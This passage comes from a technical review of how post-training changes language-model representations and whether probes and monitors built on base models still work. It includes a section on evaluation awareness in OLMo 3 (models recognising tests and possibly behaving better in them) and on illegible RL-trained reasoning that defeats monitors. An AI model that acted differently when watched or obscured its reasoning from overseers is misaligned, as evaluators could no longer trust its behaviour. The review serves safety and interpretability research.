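For authorship, the performance of hybrids built from base and SFT layers depended on the lower layers rather than the upper ones, so post-training altered more than the last step before the answer. An Apertus hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model scored +0.59 on the summaries, slightly above the base model, while the reverse hybrid scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, replacing the first 16 layers of the SFT model with base layers restored base-level performance. For negation,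 the responsible weights were in layers 9 to 16.

Some hybrids scored outside the range of their two parents. The reverse Apertus hybrid scored −0.50, much worse than the SFT model's −0.04. Hybrids behaved normally on a control task that post-training had barely affected, but scores on that task were far from chance, so small disturbances matter less there. Stitching therefore shows which weights are enough to carry the difference, but the model may compute it elsewhere.

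To find which tokens were involved, Laubrock ran one checkpoint and replaced its activations on selected tokens at one layer with those from the other checkpoint. For authorship, from layer 14 of 32 onward, replacing the activations on the text itself made no difference in either OLMo 2 or Apertus. Replacing them on the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue, transferred much or all of the change. Minder and colleagues had found that much of chat training's effect occurs at the markers between turns. Laubrock's prompts contained no such markers, so the effect seems to occur at the tokens that present the task, whether those are markers or ordinary words.

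The results are less consistent in the lower layers. In Apertus, the activations on the text carried between 22% and 64% of the change at various layers up to the twelfth, depending on the layer and the direction of the exchange. In OLMo 2 they carried none. For negation, the effect was larger in OLMo 2 than in Apertus. At layer 12 of OLMo 2, the SFT model's activations on the statement alone produced 82% of the repair in the base model, compared with peaks of 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B.

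The OLMo 2 result held when the statement came before the question, so the model's encoding of the statement could not depend on what it would be asked to judge. SFT had changed how the model encodes a negated sentence. The base model's upper layers could use the new encoding correctly, so in this case the base model's problem was in how it represented the sentence.

### Old probes on new checkpoints

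Laubrock also trained probes on one checkpoint and tested them on the other. On the tokens of the text, the average loss in $d'$ was at most 0.15 at any depth. Many of those probes had the maximum score, which can hide losses, but the largest loss was only 0.16 on the chats, where scores were low enough to show a decline. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, the loss in the upper third of the network averaged 0.7 to 1.9 on the authorship texts. A monitor built on the base model could therefore work well on the user's text but poorly a few tokens later.

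Retraining the probe did not always recover the information. In four of the six families, probes trained on the post-trained model's last token did worse on at least one set of texts than probes trained on the base model's. The largest drops in $d'$ were 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.70 in OLMo 3 Think, 0.57 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 in Qwen3. OLMo 2 showed no decline, and Apertus showed mixed results. The small-change claim therefore fails at the last token, because the post-trained model encodes the information differently there and sometimes encodes less of it.

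### Two thousand added labels

The released checkpoints can't show which part of the training data caused a change. Laubrock tested this by using small adapters to fine-tune the OLMo 2 base model several times on the same 20,000 conversations. For some versions, the training data also included 1,994 authorship judgments about German news articles, with correct labels in one version and random labels in another.

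| Texts judged ($d'$ of the answers) | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels | Official SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles not used in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | −0.14 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.54 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three kinds of text but pushed them below chance on the fourth, chats. This happened because the differences between AI-written and human-written news are not the same as those between AI-written and human-written chats. A probe that Laubrock trained on news in the base model also ranked the chats backwards. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers on individual chats, compared with 0.04 for the model trained on random labels. Fine-tuning had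 apparently connected the answer to a direction that the base model already had.

This is the study's strongest evidence that training can change readout without changing the representation, because the versions differed only in the added labels. Probes transferred from the base model to the fine-tuned ones with almost no loss on the text. At the last token, on the newspaper segments, the loss was 2.09 with correct labels, 0.86 with random labels and 0.22 with conversations only. Random labels reorganized the answer position considerably but barely changed how good the answers were, so the amount of change there is a poor guide to the change in behaviour.

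The experiment does not explain the original decline. The version trained only on conversations did not reproduce it, perhaps because it used only 2% of the official data and adapters that restrict how the weights can change. A keyword search of OLMo 2's SFT mixture found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false and none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This fits the idea that models improve at judgments they were trained to make, but the search can miss requests, and two datasets are too few to establish a cause.

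### Evaluation awareness in OLMo 3

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It worries safety researchers because a model that recognizes tests might behave better in them than elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for it in the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 3 at four stages: base, SFT, DPO and the final reasoning model, Think.

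They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. The two prompts in a pair differed only in framing, for example "You are talking to a real user" against "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer, they subtracted the activation on the last token of the evaluation prompt from that of the user prompt and averaged over the pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(a(x_i^{user}) - a(x_i^{test})\big)$$

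They recomputed this direction at every stage. The directions from SFT, DPO and Think had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, so they differed by under 4°. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity with them of only 0.72 (about 44°) in the 7B model and 0.83 (about 34°) in the 32B model. The direction also separated benchmark prompts from real user requests in the base model, and this separation improved after SFT and then stayed roughly stable.

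Tsatsos showed that a few very large coordinates can distort a raw cosine, so 0.998 may overstate the agreement. Heidari and colleagues formatted prompts with each model's chat template. If the base model received a different format from the others, some of its distance from them comes from the format rather than from training. The contrast between the first stage and the later ones is still large.

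Behaviour changed in a different pattern. The table gives the share of 3,000 answers to an honesty benchmark in which a judge model found at least a weak sign that the answering model thought it was being tested.

| | Base | SFT | DPO | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Some of the jump at SFT probably comes from the later checkpoints writing out their reasoning, which the base model did not do. That can't explain the 32B model's rise from DPO to Think, which happened while the direction hardly moved. The direction's score also can't account for the judge's score on individual prompts, since the two correlated at less than 0.19 in every model.

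The effect of steering also changed from stage to stage. Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the evaluation side and measured how much more the model remarked on being tested. In the 7B model, the largest effect grew at each stage. In the 32B model, it was strongest in the base model, shrank after SFT and partly returned in Think. The abstract's description of effects that grow at every stage therefore fits only the 7B model. After a further stage of training, a probe may still work while a steering intervention along the same direction needs recalibrating.

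### Remembering what the prompt said

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether a model can remember pairings given in its prompt. Each prompt assigned tasks to several names, followed by distracting text and a question about one name's task. They ran 400 trials on each of the four checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B.

The base model answered wrongly in 194 trials. That number fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after the final RLVR stage. A probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. The timing matches the authorship results, but here the information also became more available to the probe. The model's accuracy rose by 34 percentage points and the probe's by about 17.

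SFT may not have improved the model's memory of the pairings. The probe reads the last token of the question, where the model is already forming its answer, so a model that answers better will tend to be easier to probe there. A probe on the tokens where the pairing first appears would distinguish better memory from better answering. Ravulapalli and Chadha also caution that the comparison does not establish at which stage the representation formed.

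Ravulapalli and Chadha also followed one of the RL-Zero lines of OLMo 3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. With ten pairings in the prompt, the share of correct answers fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint showed no detectable trend. It looks as if the model kept the information but got worse at using it. The evidence is weak, though, because with 300 trials per checkpoint the fall is only about twice its standard error, even if the trials are independent. In the same paper's comparison of frozen and refitted probes during training on a coding reward, the refitted probe's accuracy showed a statistically significant decline. The paper does not reconcile the two results, so the model may have lost some information as well.

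### Probes need fewer labels after post-training

The last of the four studies, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), measured how easily a probe can learn a property. Wu and Wei generated pairs of true and false statements from a public database of facts, enough for up to a million labelled examples. They measured a probe's error as 1 minus its AUC, so random guessing gives an error of 0.5. They used the same prompt format for every OLMo 3 checkpoint.

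| Model | Labels | Error, base | Error, post-trained checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1,000,000 | 0.111 | about 0.096 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1,000,000 | 0.072 | about 0.062 |

With a million labels, the errors of each model's SFT, DPO and final checkpoints were within 0.002 of one another, so the gain was complete after SFT. With 1,000 labels, DPO lowered the error further in the 7B model, from 0.16 to 0.14, but not in the 32B model.

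Wu and Wei summarize such learning curves with a formula for the error of a model with $N$ billion parameters and a probe trained on $D$ labels:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B^g}{B^g + (D\sqrt{N})^g}$$

$E(N)$ is the lowest error the probe can reach on that model, and $g$ sets how steeply the error falls. The probe is halfway from chance to its lowest error when $D = B/\sqrt{N}$. Across seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the fitted $B$ was 281 for the base models and 16 for the chat versions. For the 7B model, the probe therefore needs about 100 labels to get halfway before post-training and about 6 after it. The figure of 6 is an extrapolation, since the smallest training set had 32 labels.

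Post-training therefore made truth easier to detect, at least at the last token of the prompt, where these probes were applied. This helps developers who must build a new probe for each new model, but it doesn't show that an old probe would still work, because Wu and Wei trained a new one for every checkpoint. Laubrock also found that probing for assorted facts worked slightly less well after post-training in the Think line of OLMo 3 7B, with $d'$ falling from 1.89 to 1.64. Wu and Wei tested the Instruct model of that size with different facts and prompts, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

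Wu and Wei also ran the same probes on OLMo 3 7B at the end of its main pretraining phase, before mid-training. With a million labels, the error was 0.151, compared with 0.111 for the released base model. In the 32B model, the error fell from 0.103 to 0.072 over the same period. The late phases of pretraining thus reduced the probe's error about three times as much as all of post-training did. A comparison of only the base and chat models would show a small change, largely because a bigger one had already happened before the base model was released.

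### Does the pattern hold in larger models?

Two of the four studies included a 32B model. In both, most of the measured change in the probes came at SFT, as it did at 7B. The evidence on whether larger models change less is mixed. The evaluation-awareness direction turned by about 34° in the 32B model and 44° in the 7B model, which suggests that larger models do change less. But post-training lowered the truth probe's error by about 14% in both sizes of OLMo 3. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, the chat versions had 0.60 to 0.87 times the error of their base models. Error fell slightly faster with size in the chat versions, so larger models gained at least as much from post-training.

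The claim about readout has less support in larger models. Laubrock swapped activations only in models of up to 12 billion parameters, and notes that larger ones might not show the below-chance judgments. At 32B, the main hint of a change in readout is that Think's outputs more often mentioned being tested than the DPO checkpoint's did, although the internal direction was almost the same in both.

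The tendency for readout to change more than representation depends on where one measures. It holds for authorship in OLMo 2, where the text activations accounted for none of the change, but not for negation in the same model, where they accounted for most of it at layer 12. The tokens after the text contain both the model's summary of the text and the beginnings of its answer, and no probe at those tokens can fully separate the two.

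### Refitting a probe or reusing an old one

Much of the evidence that change levels off after SFT comes from probes that researchers refitted at each checkpoint. A refitted probe can score the same before and after a stage even if the direction it uses has changed completely. A frozen probe, which is fitted at one checkpoint and reused unchanged on later ones, tests whether the model still encodes the property in the same way. The frozen result matters to a developer who deploys an updated model without collecting new labels, because they have to rely on the old probe.

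After SFT, the base model's probe often loses much of its accuracy at the last token, even when a probe refitted there does as well as before or better. The cosine of 0.998 suggests that a probe built on the SFT checkpoint would also work on the DPO and Think checkpoints, though Heidari and colleagues did not test a probe from one stage on the next. It would therefore be safer to build a monitor on the SFT checkpoint than on the base model.

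That advice assumes that the later stages stay as short and gentle as in these models. During code training, Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe lost about twice as much accuracy as the refitted one. They followed the RL-Zero line, which had no SFT, so reinforcement learning was its first post-training stage. The frozen probe may have lost more accuracy because the reinforcement learning ran for a long time, or because the first post-training stage has this effect whatever the training method.

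## Reinforcement learning and distillation for reasoning

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. Developers train them to do this mainly through distillation, which here means SFT on reasoning that a stronger model wrote, and RLVR, an on-policy method in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems. The early comparisons of base and chat models covered neither method. In the OLMo and Apertus checkpoints, reinforcement learning mostly follows a much larger SFT stage.

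Distillation and on-policy reinforcement learning seem to change a model differently. Distillation alters almost every weight, and steering the base model recovers little of its effect. On-policy reinforcement learning alters fewer stored weights and fewer next-token predictions, and steering recovers much more of its effect. Most of this evidence concerns weights and outputs, so it is only indirect evidence about whether probes and dictionaries trained on a base model would still work after either method.

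### How the weight matrices change

Each weight matrix in a model turns one vector into another. Singular value decomposition breaks that operation into simple parts:

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The matrix splits its input into components along a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of $V$. It multiplies each component by its own strength, called a singular value, and outputs the result along the matching direction in a second perpendicular set, the columns of $U$. The singular values are the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$.

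He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, applied this to four base models, their instruction-tuned versions, and versions that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. Within each matrix, post-training multiplied nearly all the singular values by the same factor. The table gives the average factors.

| Base model | Instruction-tuned, all matrices | Distilled, most matrices | Distilled, attention output matrix |
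|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.95–0.97 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.97–0.98 | 1.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.40 |

The attention output matrix, which writes the result of attention into the residual stream, grew by about 40% in every distilled model. He and Cao treat this growth as characteristic of reasoning models and suggest that it makes a model less likely to stop writing. But DeepSeek trained all four distilled models, so the growth could also be specific to DeepSeek's procedure.

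They also found that the two sets of directions turn together, so that a single rotation $Q$ approximately describes both:

$$W_{post} \approx (U_{base}\, Q)\,(\alpha \Sigma_{base})\,(V_{base}\, Q)^\top$$

To test the formula, He and Cao replaced every singular value in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 0.9 times the base model's value. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 85%, but it fell to zero when they used singular values from a base model with different pretraining data. It also fell to zero when they undid the rotation on one side of the attention matrices, and returned to 84.5% when they applied the other side's rotation there. They conclude that post-training reorients a structure built during pretraining.

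The shared rotation is less remarkable than it looks. Suppose we add a small matrix $E$ to $W$, and write $e_{ij} = u_i^\top E\, v_j$, where $u_i$ and $v_j$ are columns of $U$ and $V$. To first order, the rotation between directions $i$ and $j$ has a part that both sets share and a part by which they differ:

$$\text{shared} = \frac{e_{ij} + e_{ji}}{2(\sigma_j - \sigma_i)}, \qquad \text{difference} = \frac{e_{ij} - e_{ji}}{\sigma_j + \sigma_i}$$

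A large matrix has many nearly equal singular values, which makes the first denominator tiny. So almost any small change, including random noise, will rotate the two sets of directions together while barely changing the singular values. The comparison with a different base model can't rule out this explanation, because two base models differ by far more than a small change. Random noise of the same size as the real update would be a better control.

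He and Cao saw the same pattern in three models trained with reinforcement learning, and inferred that reinforcement learning and SFT have essentially the same effect on a model's weights. That doesn't follow if small changes of any kind produce the pattern. The results do support the claim that the weights moved little from their pretrained values, apart from the overall scale and the attention output matrix.

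The tests on distilled models are weaker evidence because He and Cao cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which is too short for many long chains of reasoning. Under that limit, the distilled 1.5B model scored 63% on GSM8K. Swapping in the scaled base values raised the score to 69% but also shortened the answers, so the score may have risen only because more answers finished within the limit.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

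Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, reported that reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of a model's weights unchanged. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no SFT, 86% of the weights were unchanged.

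These percentages depend on what counts as a change. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, so they could miss a weight near 0.001 moving to the next value the format can store. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test that detects every stored change. By that test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and the gap between the two kinds of training remained.

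| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Distillation from R1 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B base | SFT on mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| The SFT model in the row above | Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | More than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 38.4% |
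| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 91.7% |

Mukherjee and colleagues thought that most of the unchanged weights had received no training signal. Later work suggests that rounding is the cause. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the training signal reaches weights throughout the model, but most of the resulting updates are too small to change weights stored in bfloat16. Near 0.02, for example, bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of that size changes only if the update exceeds about 0.00006. With a learning rate of 0.000001, that takes roughly sixty steps in the same direction. Reinforcement learning needs low learning rates to stay stable, while SFT tolerates higher ones. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

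Rounding explains only part of this, because training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small updates can add up. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning also tends to change the same parts of a model. In five runs from one starting model, with different data and algorithms, the sets of changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict (in one layer, the overlap ratio was about 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance). The changed weights tended not to be the ones that matter most to a matrix's largest singular values. SFT did target those weights, and it rotated the corresponding directions more than reinforcement learning did.

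Two runs can change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared updates across models and found that reinforcement learning updates differed in direction, whereas SFT updates shared their main directions. One reinforcement learning run therefore can't be used to predict how the next will affect a particular probe.

The source of the training text may affect how many weights change more than the training objective does. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of weights unchanged, much as reinforcement learning does. DPO on text unlike the model's own left about 7% unchanged. A model already assigns its own answers a high probability, so learning from them requires little adjustment. However, these public models may have been trained with different learning rates, which could explain part of the difference.

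In both papers, longer training changed more weights. Mukherjee and colleagues followed one run in which the share of unchanged weights fell gradually and seemed to settle near 80%. Zhu and colleagues found that a run of more than 3,000 steps left 38% of weights unchanged, compared with 46% to 54% in three other runs from the same model. The longer run also used more varied tasks, so length alone may not explain the difference.

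### Why small changes to weights can have large effects

Counting the weights that changed reveals little about what the model computes. Suppose one output of a weight matrix is the sum of 4,096 inputs, each multiplied by its weight, where every input is +1 or −1 and every weight is about 0.02 in size with a random sign. The output is then typically about $0.02 \times \sqrt{4096} = 1.28$ in size. If each weight changes by 0.001, one twentieth of its size, always in the direction that raises the output for these inputs, the output rises by $4096 \times 0.001 \approx 4.1$, more than three times its usual size. Random changes of the same size would shift it by only about 0.06.

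Training produces the first kind of change, because it adjusts weights to push the output in a chosen direction. This fits Duan's finding that storing weights at lower precision rarely damaged a probe, while small trained adapters often did. Depth adds to the effect, because each layer passes its altered output to the next.

Sparse updates can still span many directions. Mukherjee and colleagues computed the rank of each update matrix, the number of independent directions in which the update can alter the output, and found ranks above 99% of the maximum. Changing a tenth of a matrix's entries can in principle alter its output in every direction.

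Activations give a more direct comparison. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (ICLR 2026) estimated how strongly the connections inside several models contribute to their answers to mathematics problems. After online reinforcement learning, the signals were stronger on average and spread more widely across connections. After DPO, the changes were much weaker or inconsistent. Mukherjee and colleagues found that both methods leave most weights unchanged, so the number of changed weights evidently doesn't determine how much the internal signals change.

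Stronger and more widely spread signals need not involve new features, so this change in activations could leave a dictionary's coverage intact. But a probe with a fixed threshold could start to misclassify inputs if the signals it reads became stronger.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

If training mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, triggering those steps at the right moments in the base model should recover much of the improvement. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models.

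They first trained a very small SAE on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. With only 5 to 15 features, the SAE sorts sentences into broad categories, such as checking an intermediate result. For each category, they then trained a steering vector to make the base model predict the next word the reasoning model would have written.

The final step combines the two models. Both read the same text, and the base model writes as usual while they agree on the next token. When they disagree, the SAE picks a category from the reasoning model's activation, and the matching vector steers the base model, which still chooses the token. Venhoff and colleagues report how much of the gap in accuracy this closes:

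$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) reasoning models in the table come from applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models. Alibaba first trained QwQ-32B on examples of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
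| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
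| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

On average, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the ORZ models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled models, which matches the first two benchmarks, but the average over all three is about 8%. The cleanest comparison is at 32 billion parameters, where the three reasoning models share a base model and reach similar accuracy. There, steering recovered roughly three to four times as much of the gap for ORZ-32B as for the other two.

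Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. Their controls show that the choice of steering vector matters. For two ORZ models, steering with random vectors made the base model worse, and choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

The 76% should be read cautiously because recovery on the two harder sets of problems was much lower for the 7B and 32B models than for the smaller ones. On MATH500, steering raised the 32B base model from 61% to 82%, but ORZ-32B reached 96%. The unexplained part is largest in the models closest to frontier size, although four models are too few to establish a trend.

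The base scores may also understate what the base models can do. The 32B base model did slightly worse than the 7B one on all three benchmarks, which would be odd if the scores measured only ability. A base model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong because it fails to stop or formats the answer badly. If steering fixes such faults, part of the recovery has little to do with reasoning.

Finally, the hybrid depends on the reasoning model at every token. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors applied to 5% to 12% of tokens can't carry enough information to produce correct answers by themselves. But a choice among 15 categories carries up to 3.9 bits, so 40 choices could carry about 150 bits, far more than a numerical answer needs. Nothing suggests that the hybrid gets its answers from the reasoning model this way, but applying vectors to so few tokens doesn't rule it out.

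The low recovery for distilled models is weaker evidence than the high recovery for ORZ models, because it could mean either that distillation created new mechanisms or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, that they failed to find the right vectors.

### A base-model direction that triggers backtracking

Steering the base model recovered nothing for some distilled models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Yet Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) had found that at least one reasoning behaviour in that same model uses something the base model already represents (*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*).

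The behaviour is backtracking, in which the model breaks off one approach and tries another, often with the word "Wait". Ward and colleagues had the distilled model solve problems, and a judge model marked the places where it backtracked. They then ran this text through the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and collected activations at layer 10 from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. The steering vector is the average of these activations minus the average at comparable positions throughout the text:

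$$v = \mathrm{mean}\big(a_{base} : \text{shortly before backtracking}\big) - \mathrm{mean}\big(a_{base}\big)$$

Adding this vector to the distilled model's activations made the model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as effectively as a vector from the distilled model itself. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither vector, at any strength, made the base model backtrack.

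The base model plausibly already represents something like "this line of reasoning is in trouble", which helps it predict what a human author will write next. Distillation may then have taught later layers to respond by backtracking. The vector doesn't directly raise the probability of the word "wait", which suggests that it represents something more abstract than the word itself. On this reading, distillation largely preserved the representation but changed its readout.

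This also explains why the results from Ward and colleagues are consistent with the failed recovery in the same model. Steering a base model works only if its later layers already respond to the steering in the right way. If distillation created that response, steering the base model along the right direction fails, even though the base model already contained that direction.

The backtracking result covers one behaviour in one model, and the direction is only part of the mechanism. When Ward and colleagues used the direction as a probe, it did not cleanly track backtracking. It was active across much of the text, and backtracking sometimes happened without it. Adding random noise also increased the use of "wait" noticeably, though less than adding the direction did. A cosine of 0.74 corresponds to an angle of about 42°, so a monitor built on the base model's direction could still lose accuracy.

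### Features around the word "wait"

A crosscoder study of the same pair of models seems to contradict this, because it assigned many of the relevant features to the reasoning model alone. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the probability of "wait" just before the distilled model wrote it. They examined the 50 features that raised that probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

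Many of the features in both groups exist in both models, but a surprisingly large number appeared to exist only in the distilled model, especially among those that lower the probability of "wait". Some of the features that lower it are active when the model restarts from an earlier step or gives its final answer, so they seem to represent alternatives to stopping and reconsidering.

The crosscoder fault described earlier could explain much of this result. Troitskii and colleagues trained their crosscoder with the original sparsity penalty, which can shrink a real base-model vector to zero or split one shared concept into two features. In Gemma 2 2B, most features that looked specific to the chat model were false positives of this kind. Troitskii and colleagues cite the Gemma finding and advise caution about their own classification.

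These features may be especially prone to the fault, because the penalty would remove the base vector of a feature that contributes strongly to the distilled model's activations but only weakly to the base model's. Ward and colleagues found a backtracking direction in the base model, which shows that something relevant is present there. Fitting each supposedly new feature to the base model's activations, as Minder and colleagues did for Gemma, would show how many are truly absent from it.

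The steering results don't depend on the classification. They show that some features influence the distilled model's reasoning, wherever those features came from. Troitskii and colleagues added one feature at a time to the model's activations while it looked for three prime numbers that sum to 100. One feature made it return to its initial approach, and another made it repeatedly express uncertainty.

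### Which next-token predictions change

Someone who compares a base model's predictions with those of its reinforcement-trained version finds very little difference on most tokens. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, ran both models on text that the trained version had written for AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. At each position they compared the two probability distributions over the next token, $p$ and $q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

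$$D_{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Meng and colleagues studied two versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning. For SimpleRL, whose training restricted how far the model could move from its starting point, the divergence from the base model's predictions was close to zero at more than 98% of token positions. For DAPO, which used looser limits and reached much higher accuracy, it was close to zero at 83%. SFT on the same base model changed predictions at considerably more positions. Where reinforcement learning changed a prediction, it mostly moved probability between tokens that were already likely under the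 base model.

The few changed positions account for most of the improvement. Meng and colleagues generated text with the base model but substituted SimpleRL's token at positions where the two models differed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to about 25%, which matches SimpleRL's own accuracy. Conversely, replacing about 5% of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's lowered its accuracy to 8%.

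Agreement on the next token is weak evidence that two models are similar internally. Much of a mathematical solution is digits and symbols that any competent model can predict, and two models may reach the same prediction by different computations. The result is more useful as another reason to distrust dictionary scores averaged over all tokens. The difference between SimpleRL and DAPO also suggests that stronger training affects more of the text.

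### Reasoning that drifts from ordinary language

RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so a model's written reasoning can drift away from ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied this drift in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They trained the base models of Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B on school mathematics problems, five times each with SFT and five times each with reinforcement learning.

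The test of legibility was whether other small models could guess the answer from part of a chain of reasoning, without seeing the problem. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning than after SFT, even between checkpoints with similar accuracy. Models from different reinforcement learning runs were also worse at guessing answers from each other's reasoning than models from different SFT runs were, so each reinforcement learning run seems to have changed the reasoning in a different way.

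Qwen showed almost no drift, perhaps because it had less to learn. The base model often solved a problem but then went on to another one instead of stopping, which lost it the credit. Sullivan and Koller attribute about two thirds of Qwen's gain to learning when to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve few problems at the start and had to learn new ways to solve them. This suggests that drift occurs when reinforcement learning has to teach something new.

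Sullivan and Koller's legibility test measures how well a reader can guess the answer, so even reasoning in plain English would score badly if it skipped steps. They do give examples of odd usage, such as a model that confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

They also prove that RLVR permits unlimited drift while SFT does not. This is less alarming than it sounds because of how they define drift:

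$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}\big(P^{human}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

This quantity grows without limit as the probability that the model $\pi$ gives to something a person might write approaches zero. A model that always solved problems in the same clear English would therefore have enormous drift. The proof shows that RLVR doesn't prevent strange language, and the experiments provide the evidence that such language appears.

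Frontier models can show stronger drift than these small ones. Sullivan and Koller quote barely intelligible fragments of GPT-5's internal reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They also cite work by Jose, who found that removing the illegible parts of frontier models' reasoning made performance considerably worse. These reports cover individual models, and nobody has measured frontier models and the 1B models on the same scale.

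Unusual language suggests that internal representations have changed, because a model that uses words in new ways has to process them differently when they appear in its earlier reasoning. If "illusions" has come to mean "a step to check", the activations on that word should carry the new meaning, at least in the later layers. Jose's result also supports this, since it implies that the models use the strange passages. But some of the benefit of those passages could come from the extra computation that more tokens allow, regardless of their content.

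The drift doesn't prove that representations have changed, because a different readout could also produce it. The model might represent "a step to check" exactly as the base model did but have learned to express it with another word. Old features might also be firing in new contexts, as in feature drift. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to examine the activations on the drifted text, which Sullivan and Koller did not do.

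A monitor could fail on illegible reasoning even if the model's internals were unchanged. The base dictionaries that Galichin and colleagues tested did worse on ordinary conversation than on pretraining text, and illegible reasoning is even less like the text a dictionary is trained on.

### How far the reinforcement learning results reach

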